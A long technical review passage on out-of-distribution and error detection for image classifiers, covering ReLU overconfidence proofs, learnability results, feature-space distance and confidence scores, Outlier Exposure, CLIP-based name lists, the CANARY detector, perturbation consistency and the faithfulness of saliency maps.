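Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of network becomes almost certain of its answer on nearly any input that is far enough away. The proof covers networks that combine linear layers, including convolutions, with the ReLU function max(0, t), which replaces negative values with zero. It has four steps:

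1. For a fixed pattern of zero and non-zero units, the whole network reduces to f(x) = Vx + a. The number of patterns is finite, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. The ray must eventually stay in a single region.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. As α grows, the class with the largest vₖ · x pulls further and further ahead of the others.
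4. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so the top probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical within a region, because the corresponding classes would never separate. It also excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie exactly in step 3. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on V very weak for a normally trained network.

Suppose two classes have logits 0.3α and 0.1α + 1. At α = 1, the network assigns the second class a probability of 0.69. It assigns the first class 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 50, although the input resembles that class no more than before. If the logits are divided by a temperature, as in ODIN, α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

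Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

A radial basis function network doesn't become overconfident far from its training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), where the xₗ are training examples, so far from all of them every logit approaches zero and the class probabilities become equal. The overconfidence of ReLU networks therefore comes from their architecture and not from softmax alone. Distance-based detection can still work on a ReLU network, because its features usually grow as the input moves out along a ray, which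 takes them away from the training features.

### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked a more general question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on ID data, approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow, for every combination of ID and OOD distributions that the problem allows.

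A classifier cannot learn to recognise what it was never taught if the ID and OOD distributions can overlap freely. Suppose 20% of ID images and 50% of OOD images fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them. If 10% of incoming images are OOD, accepting everything in the region causes errors on 5% of all images, and rejecting it causes errors on 18%. If half are OOD, accepting causes errors on 25% and rejecting on only 10%. The best decision depends on the OOD images, and ID training data provides no information about them, however much of it there is.

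Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a small CIFAR photograph has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. A guarantee that holds as the training set grows without limit is of little practical use when no real training set covers a noticeable share of these images.

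The results are more encouraging for far OOD. If a known minimum distance separates all ID inputs from all OOD inputs, nearest-neighbour detection can succeed under some further conditions. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID inputs, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether they can be detected. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of images that are OOD, so not knowing that share can't be the only obstacle.

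Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability requires one fixed number of training examples to be enough for every allowed distribution. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing examples until it has enough, and some distributions may need far more than others.

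If the minimum distance τ between ID and OOD inputs is known, it is enough to accept every input within τ of a training example. Suppose inputs are single numbers, τ is 0.6, and the training examples are 1, 2 and 4. This rule never accepts an OOD input, but it rejects an ID input at 3 until the training set includes an example within 0.6 of it. More data gradually reduce such errors. If the ID inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, a fixed number of examples is enough.

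Garov and Chaudhuri also show that near OOD is learnable when the two distributions don't overlap and at least one has a smooth enough density, with known limits on how fast it changes. Lack of overlap alone is not enough, even under the relaxed definition, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions, and an algorithm that guards against all the corresponding OOD distributions must reject too many ID inputs. This result disproved Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection would be learnable for simple enough families of classifiers.

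These theorems explain why detectors can work well on some benchmarks even though no universal detector exists. The positive results assume that in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, so their practical value depends on whether the two stay separate in the features the detector uses. No photograph of a dog is also a photograph of a cat, but a classifier can give the two nearly the same features, and the positive results then don't apply to a detector that uses those features.

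### What the features contain

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that using classifiers as detectors has a basic flaw, because neither feature distance nor confidence measures the probability that an image comes from another distribution. Feature distance measures whether the image produces unusual features, and confidence measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose.

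Their simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images of cats, trucks and aeroplanes, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The model could learn to tell cats from trucks and aeroplanes without learning any features that distinguish cats from dogs.

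Training on only three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD, whose images belong to categories outside those thousand. For each network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD images using the network's features, and tested it on new images from the same sources. A real detector doesn't have those OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle's errors indicate how much of the difference between ID and OOD images is missing from the features.

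They then ran Mahalanobis distance twice, once on all the features and once on a small number of directions chosen with the help of the OOD images. The number of directions was 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This divides the shortfall of the ordinary Mahalanobis score into parts:

1 − A_all = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_chosen − A_all) + (A_oracle − A_chosen)

Each A is an AUROC. The terms on the right are, in order, the error from indistinguishable features, the error from irrelevant features, and the remaining error. If the ordinary score reached 0.70, the score on chosen directions 0.82 and the oracle 0.90, these terms would be 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to the shortfall of 0.30.

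Choosing the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But on ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not separate the groups clearly.

Irrelevant features make unfamiliar images harder to detect because they add random variation to the distance. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and an unfamiliar image is three standard deviations from the mean in one direction but ordinary in all the others. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is then 8 higher than average. With 32 features, the squared distances of in-distribution images have a standard deviation of 8, so the image stands out a little. With 2,048 features, the standard deviation is 64, and a difference of 8 is hard to notice.

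The useful directions differ between OOD collections, so a developer can't keep one set for all of them. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images. ViM and a modified Mahalanobis score are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using ID data alone, but on the transformers they brought negligible gains or did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

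Li and colleagues overstate somewhat when they call the oracle's error irreducible. Their oracle draws a flat boundary through the features of the last layer. A curved boundary might separate more images, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one has lost. The experiment also weakens part of their argument, because wherever the oracle succeeds, the classifier did learn features that distinguish the unknown classes, and the detector lacks a way to identify them.

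In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports a similar gap in 19 tests on seven data sets, including scanned documents and newsgroup posts. He recorded how a classifier's features changed when he switched off random parts of the network. A linear classifier trained on these records with ID and OOD labels separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only on ID data matched it. For posts about Mac hardware, a topic left out of training, the linear classifier reached 0.88, while the detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60.

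"Not detectable" overstates some of these results. When Balachandran left memos out of a document classifier's training, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the classifier that had the labels. His own detector had earlier scored 0.33 on memos because the test wrongly counted them as OOD. Memos were in the training data that time, so the detector had correctly treated them as familiar.

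A classifier trained on a single domain, such as medical scans or satellite images, may retain even less information. If every training image is a chest X-ray, recognising X-rays doesn't help it choose between the labels. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) claims to prove that supervised training on such data removes all information about the domain from the features. The network could then fail to detect that a holiday photograph isn't an X-ray. The removal is probably complete only in an idealised network, since the usual training loss doesn't directly penalise features that are useless but harmless.

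### Confidence and ambiguity

Confidence depends on the same features, so any gaps in them affect it too. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as it had on real trucks.

They also tested 14 larger networks with ImageNet as the ID data. Over the three collections, the MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy also averaged above 60%. The table gives FPR95 for some of the networks.

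| Network | ImageNet-OOD: MSP | ImageNet-OOD: maximum logit | Textures: MSP | Textures: maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ViT-S/16 | 80% | 80% | 67% | 58% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Part of the problem is that many familiar images are ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, all of which are ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find images with several valid labels, and the networks were much less certain about these than about other in-distribution images. When they compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the confidence scores fell to about 0.6.

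A developer who wants to avoid errors may still want to reject the desk, because the standard ImageNet test counts only one of the possible labels as correct. Accepting an image that fits none of the labels can't be justified this way. The networks were about as confident on striped textures as on ImageNet photographs, and every answer on the textures was wrong.

### Replies that change only the score

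Some methods combine feature distance with confidence, in the hope that the two fail on different images. Li and colleagues put Mahalanobis distance and the MSP on the same scale and added them. The sum helped some networks detect textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another combined method, wasn't consistently better than its rivals either. When an unknown class has the same features as a known one, neither score can distinguish them, so adding the scores doesn't help.

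If missing information is the main problem for near OOD, the choice of score should matter less there. In a comparison of 21 detectors, Krumpl and colleagues found a smaller gap between the best and worst results for near OOD than for extreme or synthetic images. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a test can be hard for other reasons.

Ensembles are a stronger reply, because their members can disagree about unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of in-distribution data. They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, only one set of network weights would remain plausible and the disagreement would vanish, even though unknown classes would still exist.

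One test of the argument used a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. The features came from a trained ResNet-18 and stayed fixed, and a range of plausible weights was estimated for the last layer only. With more training data, the range narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single network.

This may not apply to full ensembles. A last layer on fixed features is simple enough for ID data to determine its weights. Whole networks can agree on every ID image and still differ on other images, because ID data don't constrain their answers there. Even unlimited ID data may therefore not remove all disagreement about unknown classes. But if none of the networks uses the information that separates dogs from cats, averaging their predictions won't recover it.

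### Showing the network sample outliers

Outlier Exposure adds information by training the network to spread its probability evenly on sample OOD images:

loss = average of −log p(true class) on ID images + α · average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ on outliers

K is the number of classes, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The method detected OOD images very well in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but its value depends largely on how far the benefit extends to kinds of outliers that were not in the training set.

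Hein and colleagues used random noise as the outliers, so they didn't need to collect unfamiliar photographs. In a second version, they altered each noise image during training to make the network as confident as possible, then trained the network to give low confidence on the altered image. The table gives the AUROC of the MSP for separating CIFAR-10 images from each kind of OOD image.

| OOD images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
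|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

The noise helped with house numbers, which the network had never seen, but not with photographs of other objects or classrooms, which look more like the training images. Test error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 8.9% with noise and fell to 8.4% with altered noise, so this version of the method did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

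Real photographs help more as outliers, but they can reduce the classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with images from 597 TinyImageNet-style categories as outliers. Detection improved for most collections of unknown classes, though not for handwritten digits. However, accuracy fell on ordinary in-distribution images, and it fell by more than 10% on images with covariate shift, which included blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same classes from other sources.

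They attribute the loss to teaching the network to be uncertain over such a wide range of inputs. A network that learns to associate unusual-looking photographs with "no known class" may do the same for a known class in unusual conditions, such as fog. For a developer who expects more fog than unknown animals, better OOD detection could mean more errors overall. The experiment used one network design and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ in other systems.

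### Adding a class for everything else

A more direct approach is to add an "other" class and train the network to assign sample outliers to it. The network can then learn features that distinguish outliers from the known classes, and it doesn't have to spread its probability over labels that don't apply.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" class. The researchers measured this closeness by using a language model to compare the class names. They found that the "other" class worked only for unknowns similar to its training examples.

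Two kinds of outlier are far too few to represent everything else, so the experiment is a harsh test of the method. A developer who includes rodents among the outliers should do better on hamsters. But what the network learns about "other" still depends on which examples the developer thought to include. Developers can collect good examples for a factory where the usual foreign objects are known, but a self-driving car will keep encountering things that nobody anticipated.

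### Learning from more images before the task

Pretraining adds information in a less targeted way. A network pretrained on many kinds of images may have features for dogs even if its final task involves only cats and trucks. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks of different sizes and training histories, up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer trained without labels on 142 million images.

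The larger networks' features separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD better, but the improvement was slow. With ViT-G/14, the oracle still ranked more than 5% of pairs of ID and OOD images the wrong way round. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle on every network. Much of that gap closed when Li and colleagues again used the OOD images to choose the directions for Mahalanobis distance.

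An error of 5% is also evidence that the features contain most of what a detector needs. Scale makes missing information less of a problem, and the harder problem for such networks is selecting which features to use. Li and colleagues themselves consider broad pretraining useful, although they don't think it corrects the underlying mismatch.

Some of the largest gains occur because the network has already learned from the supposedly unknown classes. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection of ImageNet-OOD jumped for those first trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, while ordinary accuracy changed little. Such pretraining may be useful in practice, but the improvement doesn't show that a classifier can recognise classes it was never taught.

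In single-domain tests, detection depends heavily on whether unfamiliar images come from another domain or from unknown classes in the same domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses a second network as a teacher to restore information that a single-domain classifier loses. Mahalanobis distance on the teacher's own features accepted only 1.1% of images from other domains at the 95% threshold, but 81.2% of images from unknown classes in the same domain. For example, information that identifies an image as an X-ray doesn't reveal whether it shows an unknown disease. Training the classifier with the teacher's guidance improved detection of both kinds on average, but FPR95 for same-domain classes remained high with every method.

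### Naming the other classes

Vision-language models make it possible to describe other classes in words, without collecting images of them. CLIP, the model behind ORCA, already classifies an image by comparing it with class names. A developer can add a list of other names and use the share of probability that goes to the known classes as the score:

S(x) = Σ_known exp(sₖ) / (Σ_known exp(sₖ) + Σ_other exp(sⱼ))

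Here each s is CLIP's logit for a name. Suppose a picture of a dog has logits of 24 for "cat", 18 for "truck" and 17 for "aeroplane". With only these names, the probability of "cat" is 0.997. If the list of other names includes "dog", with a logit of 29, the known classes have a total probability below 0.01, and the system rejects the picture.

The list doesn't need to contain the exact name. If it contains "wolf", with a value of 27, instead of "dog", the known classes still get only 0.05. If it contains only "banana" and "house", each with a value of 16, the known classes get 0.999 and the system accepts the picture as a cat. Adding more names makes a good match more likely, but it also raises the risk that one of the names fits an ordinary cat better than "cat" does.

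Adding the names changes the score and also gives the detector information about which of CLIP's learned distinctions are relevant. This addresses the problem of irrelevant features without any OOD images. CLIP's image features alone don't help in the same way. In Li and colleagues' tests, without the names of other classes, the MSP of a CLIP-based ViT-L/14 had an FPR95 of 69% on ImageNet-OOD.

A detector of this kind recognises the dog because CLIP has already learned to match dogs with the word "dog". The dog counts as unknown only because it isn't on the developer's list of accepted classes. There may be no useful name to add for a manufacturing defect that nobody has described, or a disease whose signs rarely appear in captioned images, and CLIP's features may not separate these from the known classes either.

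## Do explanations reveal errors that confidence misses?

An explanation-based check can separate right answers from wrong ones and still add little to a system that already has the classifier's confidence. If both scores rank the answers in nearly the same order, the check adds computation but little information. A useful test compares error detection using both scores with error detection using confidence alone. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the natural baseline, because Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax baselines did best overall across many kinds of failure.

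Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. Rejecting the 100 answers with the lowest confidence catches 60 of the errors. Two other signals, A and B, each flag 100 answers for rejection.

| Signal | Errors caught alone | Rejections that confidence did not make | Errors among these | Errors caught if confidence rejects that many more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
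| B | 30 | 90 | 25 | 15 |

Signal B is worth adding to the system because it catches ten more errors than rejecting the same number of answers by confidence would. Signal A looks much better than B, but most of the errors it catches already have low confidence, so adding it is no better than rejecting another 20 answers by confidence.

### CANARY: distance within the predicted class

Shin and Kim ran this kind of test on distances in feature space and used the results to design a detector called CANARY. CANARY produces a number and doesn't identify any region, part or concept behind an answer, so it isn't an explanation method. But the experiments measure how much of a signal's apparent value remains after accounting for confidence, and supporters of explanations need to know this too.

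The MSP reduces all of an image's features to one number. For any given image, the MSP changes fastest along one direction in feature space. A small step at right angles to that direction leaves the MSP almost unchanged, just as walking along a contour line keeps a walker at the same height. The transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so small changes in the other 767 directions barely affect the MSP. The direction of fastest change varies between images, and larger steps can change the MSP. The other directions could contain information that the MSP misses, but this argument doesn't show that they do.

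Shin and Kim built many distance scores that varied in which training images they used for comparison, how they measured distance, and how they separated the main feature directions from the rest. The choice of comparison images mattered most. On ViT-B/16, comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class, rather than with all training images, raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 percentage points.

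The 5.6-point lead was over another distance score, not over the MSP. Combining each score with the MSP cut that lead to about 0.2 points, because an image whose features fit the predicted class well usually gets a high MSP too.

CANARY still uses the predicted class, because this makes the combined score more reliable on unusual photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, comparing with all classes made the combined score worse than the MSP alone for ViT-B/16. The method has four steps:

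1. Take the training images that the classifier labels correctly, and find the 512 directions along which their features vary most. Remove these directions from every feature vector, leaving a residual like the one in ViM.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Compare this distance with those of correctly classified validation images. The share of these images with a larger distance is s_r. A similar comparison turns the MSP into s_m, which is low when the MSP is unusually low.
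4. Combine the two as S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r, where a higher S means a more trustworthy answer.

The weight w comes from ordinary validation images, so a developer doesn't need any shifted or OOD images to set it. The table shows three invented cases with w = 0.8.

| Image | s_m | s_r | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical confidence, typical residual | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Typical confidence, very unusual residual | 0.50 | 0.01 | −1.48 |
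| Low confidence, typical residual | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.98 |

The MSP ranks the first two images equally, while CANARY ranks the second well below the first. Because w is high, a moderately low MSP still counts for more than a very unusual residual.

#### How much CANARY adds

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 sets of shifted images, for 385 test conditions. Seventy-five of the sets cover 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Every image belongs to a known class, so these tests cover errors under covariate shift but not unknown classes.

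The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, and the excess AURC multiplied by 1,000. Excess AURC is the AURC minus the lowest value possible for a classifier of that accuracy.

| Classifier | Weight on MSP | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: CANARY | Excess AURC: MSP | Excess AURC: CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.840 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
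| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.830 | 0.838 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

CANARY matched or improved on the MSP in 382 of the 385 conditions by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its worst loss was 0.0002 in AUROC. That makes it a safe addition, but the count is a poor measure of the size of the benefit, since a gain of 0.0002 counts as much as a gain of 0.02. The conditions are also far from independent, because 375 of them use artificially corrupted images.

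The gains were largest on natural shifts and on classifiers whose MSP ranked errors poorly. AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, but only from 0.8575 to 0.8577 for ViT-B/16 on noisy images. Shin and Kim also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 points on average, and the other gained 0.08. They conclude that the quality of the MSP drives the gain. But different training can also change the residuals, so comparing one pair of networks doesn't establish the cause.

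Other signals failed the same test, which shows that a signal can carry some information about errors and still make a good confidence score worse. Kernel PCA's reconstruction error had an AUROC of about 0.68 to 0.75 when used alone. Combining it with the MSP by CANARY's rule gave a worse result than the MSP alone in six of eight cases, by up to 0.027. SIRC, the earlier method of combining the MSP with a second score, matched or beat the MSP in only 289 of the 385 conditions when the second score was the size of the residual, and its largest loss was 0.039.

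### Does the answer survive small changes?

Many explanation methods alter an image and measure how the output changes. A simpler check tests only whether the answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied this check in theory and in 201 evaluations.

The consistency score measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. It is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation. Label stability is the share of the six versions that keep the original label, and confidence deviation is the average change in the MSP. If five of the six versions keep the label and the MSP moves by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2 = 0.87.

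#### Why consistency may add nothing

Let the margin γ be the gap between the two highest logits, and let Δ be the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. For the label to flip, the fall in the top logit and the rise in a rival must together close the gap. The sum of two numbers is never more than √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, so a flip requires

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

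Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 0, so the margin is 2. Lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 produces a tie at 4. This change has length √2, so the two sides of the inequality are equal, and no smaller change could flip the label.

The original output already contains the margin, so the altered images can add information only through Δ. Kalita and Singh prove that if, among images with the same original logits, Δ is unrelated to whether the answer is right, then no consistency score can improve on the best score that uses those logits alone. The theorem leaves open whether consistency can improve on the MSP in practice, because that best score may be better than the MSP.

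They tested the condition by sorting images into ten groups by margin and checking whether the size of Δ separated right from wrong answers within each group. The average AUROC over 84 runs was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On ordinary images, the alterations moved the logits about as much for right answers as for wrong ones.

The inequality also lets a developer certify new images without altering them. The developer measures how far the alterations move the logits on unlabelled images, then certifies a new image if its margin exceeds a high percentile of √2 · ‖Δ‖. At a setting meant to keep images that are certified but still flip to at most 5% of all images, the rule certified 23% of images on average. In the worst run, 0.3% of all images were certified but flipped. The certificate covers only flips under these six alterations, although certified answers were also right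 more often (98.9% against 82.6%).

#### Results on ordinary images

The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones on images without added shift.

| Classifiers | MSP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new last layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Pretrained transformers with a new last layer | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
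| Thirteen pretrained networks of mixed design | 0.865 | 0.778 |

These figures compare the scores with each other, so they don't show whether consistency adds anything to confidence. To test this, Kalita and Singh fitted a model to the MSP and the margin, then added the new signals. Adding label stability raised the AUROC by 0.001, while adding both label stability and confidence deviation lowered it by 0.001. The consistency check took 8 to 15 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

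Consistency did no better than the margin at detecting confident errors, where a second check would be most useful. Each run had about 600 images with an MSP of at least 0.90, including 15 errors. On these images, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, the consistency score 0.692, and the margin 0.773.

Averaging the classifier's probabilities over altered copies of an image worked better than measuring disagreement across the copies. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Averaging did not help for the thirteen mixed networks, where both methods scored 0.865.

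#### Noise and deliberate attacks

Consistency was more useful when confidence itself was unreliable. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, the classifiers' average confidence was 38 points higher than their accuracy. The consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC on the four types of noise, and a score based on blur alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

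To use consistency, a developer must choose how much weight to give it. When Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled images with the same type of noise as the test images, consistency raised AUROC by 0.13. The gain was only 0.009 when they fitted it on ordinary images alone, and 0.002 when they fitted it on every other family of corruption, such as blur and weather. A developer would therefore need labelled examples of the noise before the system encounters it.

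Adversarial attacks were the other exception. At the smallest strength tested, the consistency score separated attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The MSP's AUROC was only 0.37 because the attack made the classifier very confident in wrong answers. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could defeat it, lowering its AUROC to 0.09 at twice that strength. But because these attacks also had to keep the answer stable, only 6% of them changed the label, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

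### Have explanation-based detectors passed the test?

Most published evidence on explanations doesn't test whether they reveal errors that confidence misses. For example, Nguyen and colleagues compared ORCA with MSP, ODIN and DOCTOR as alternatives. A higher or lower AUROC in that comparison doesn't show whether concept rankings add information to confidence scores.

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output, to predict when a driving system would fail. Its preliminary results looked better than those of one earlier method. But the researchers couldn't compare their approach with a method based on the model's uncertainty, because the published experiments on that method were too limited.

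Work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, comes closer to answering this question. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measures whether a model's answer depends on the image by blurring a region or the whole image. Errors were most common when both this measure and the model's top probability were low. According to the paper, this suggests that combining the two could catch errors that each misses.

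That is a reason to run the combination test, but it doesn't tell us the result. The paper also reports almost no correlation between its measure and the confidence that models express in words (between −0.08 and 0.05). Low correlation doesn't show that the measure catches errors that confidence misses, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with confidence. When a model gives no verbal confidence, the paper recommends a combined score that adds the region and whole-image versions of the same measure.

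In *SIEVES* (2026), a model zooms in on parts of an image as it answers a question. A second model scores whether the answer seems correct, whether the crops show the right place, and whether they support the answer. A weighted sum of these scores determines whether the system abstains. Comparing this sum with the correctness score alone would directly test whether the visual evidence helps. A positive result would still be about models that produce crops as they reason, which ordinary classifiers don't do.

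Among the detectors for image classifiers, Kirchheim and colleagues' traffic-sign rules come closest to passing. They outperformed the same networks' confidence, but only at detecting OOD images. None of these studies shows that explanations catch a classifier's errors better than the MSP does, so the claim remains unproven but not refuted.

### Confident answers from a shortcut

The best argument for explanations concerns confident answers based on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right label in the training data but may not elsewhere, like the forest behind the bears. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a confident error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. A strong shortcut can produce such features, leaving both confidence and distance normal.

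Chest X-rays are a medical example. Hospitals differ in their equipment, in the marks they put on images and in how many of their patients have pneumonia. A classifier trained on images from several hospitals can learn to recognise the hospital and use it as evidence of disease. Its predictions can then be wrong at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

Suppose a classifier gives every answer an MSP of 0.95 at a new hospital. For half of the images it relies on the lungs and is right 95% of the time. For the other half it relies on a mark in the corner and is right 60% of the time. Because the MSP never varies, its AUROC for catching errors is 0.5. A check that correctly identified which answers relied on the mark would have an AUROC of 0.75. Rejecting those answers would lower the error rate from 22.5% to 5%, but would also discard half of the answers, 60% of which are right.

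The benefit depends on the classifier using the shortcut for only some images. If it used the shortcut every time, an accurate explanation would give the same warning for every image and couldn't be used to rank the answers. The explanation would still help a developer decide whether to deploy the classifier. Explanations may therefore be better suited to auditing a model than to filtering its individual answers.

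Some confident medical errors have causes that no map of the image would reveal. Kalita and Singh studied classifiers of retinal scans whose training data contained 47% normal eyes and 8% with drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The test set contained the four classes in equal shares. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on those cases were as stable under small changes as its other answers.

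Differences in class frequencies between the training and test data caused part of the problem. Kalita and Singh corrected for them by adding the log of each class's test frequency divided by its training frequency to its logit. This raises the drusen logit by 1.14 and lowers the normal logit by 0.64. Across all their retinal models, the share of drusen cases recognised rose from 14% to 53%. An explanation map of the retina wouldn't have suggested this correction. Counting errors separately for each disease would have exposed the problem immediately.

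### Do saliency maps reflect what the model used?

An explanation can reveal a shortcut only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. A map can look plausible without being faithful, since one that only traces the edges of the main object will look sensible for almost any classifier.

One check on saliency maps replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The network loses what it learned, so a faithful map should change. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which presents a saliency method for convolutional networks, applies this check to make sure that its maps depend on the weights and don't just detect edges. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) argues that many earlier methods are inadequate because low-level features unrelated to any class strongly influence their maps.

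Stability cannot replace this check. *Poly-CAM* also measures how much maps change after tiny changes to the image, and finds that its own maps and similar ones change 10 to 100 times less than those of gradient-based and perturbation methods. But an edge detector would also give very stable maps, whatever the classifier had learned.

Attribution maps can also change when the classifier's behaviour doesn't. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this fact to alter VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, making the added amount depend on the network's response to the upper left corner of the image. The altered network gives the same probabilities, but maps computed from its logits keep highlighting that corner. Maps computed from its probabilities don't change. An error detector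 that relies on logit-based maps could therefore reject different answers from the original and altered networks, even though the two always give the same answers.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested whether explanation maps expose a known fault. The researchers trained a classifier on images of birds and dogs, with 10% of the labels swapped. They then compared its maps for the mislabelled images with those from a classifier trained on the correct labels. The paired maps had a structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested, where 1 means identical. Someone looking at the maps would have had little chance of finding the wrong labels.

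Saliency maps sometimes show the cause of a confident error. In *Bayes-TrEx* (2020), a classifier of simple computer-generated scenes was wrongly 93.5% confident that an image contained one cube. The saliency map highlighted a red metal cylinder most strongly, and removing that cylinder lowered the confidence to 29.0%, more than removing any other object did. In another scene, the same method mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but a grey cone that it had barely marked caused the mistake.

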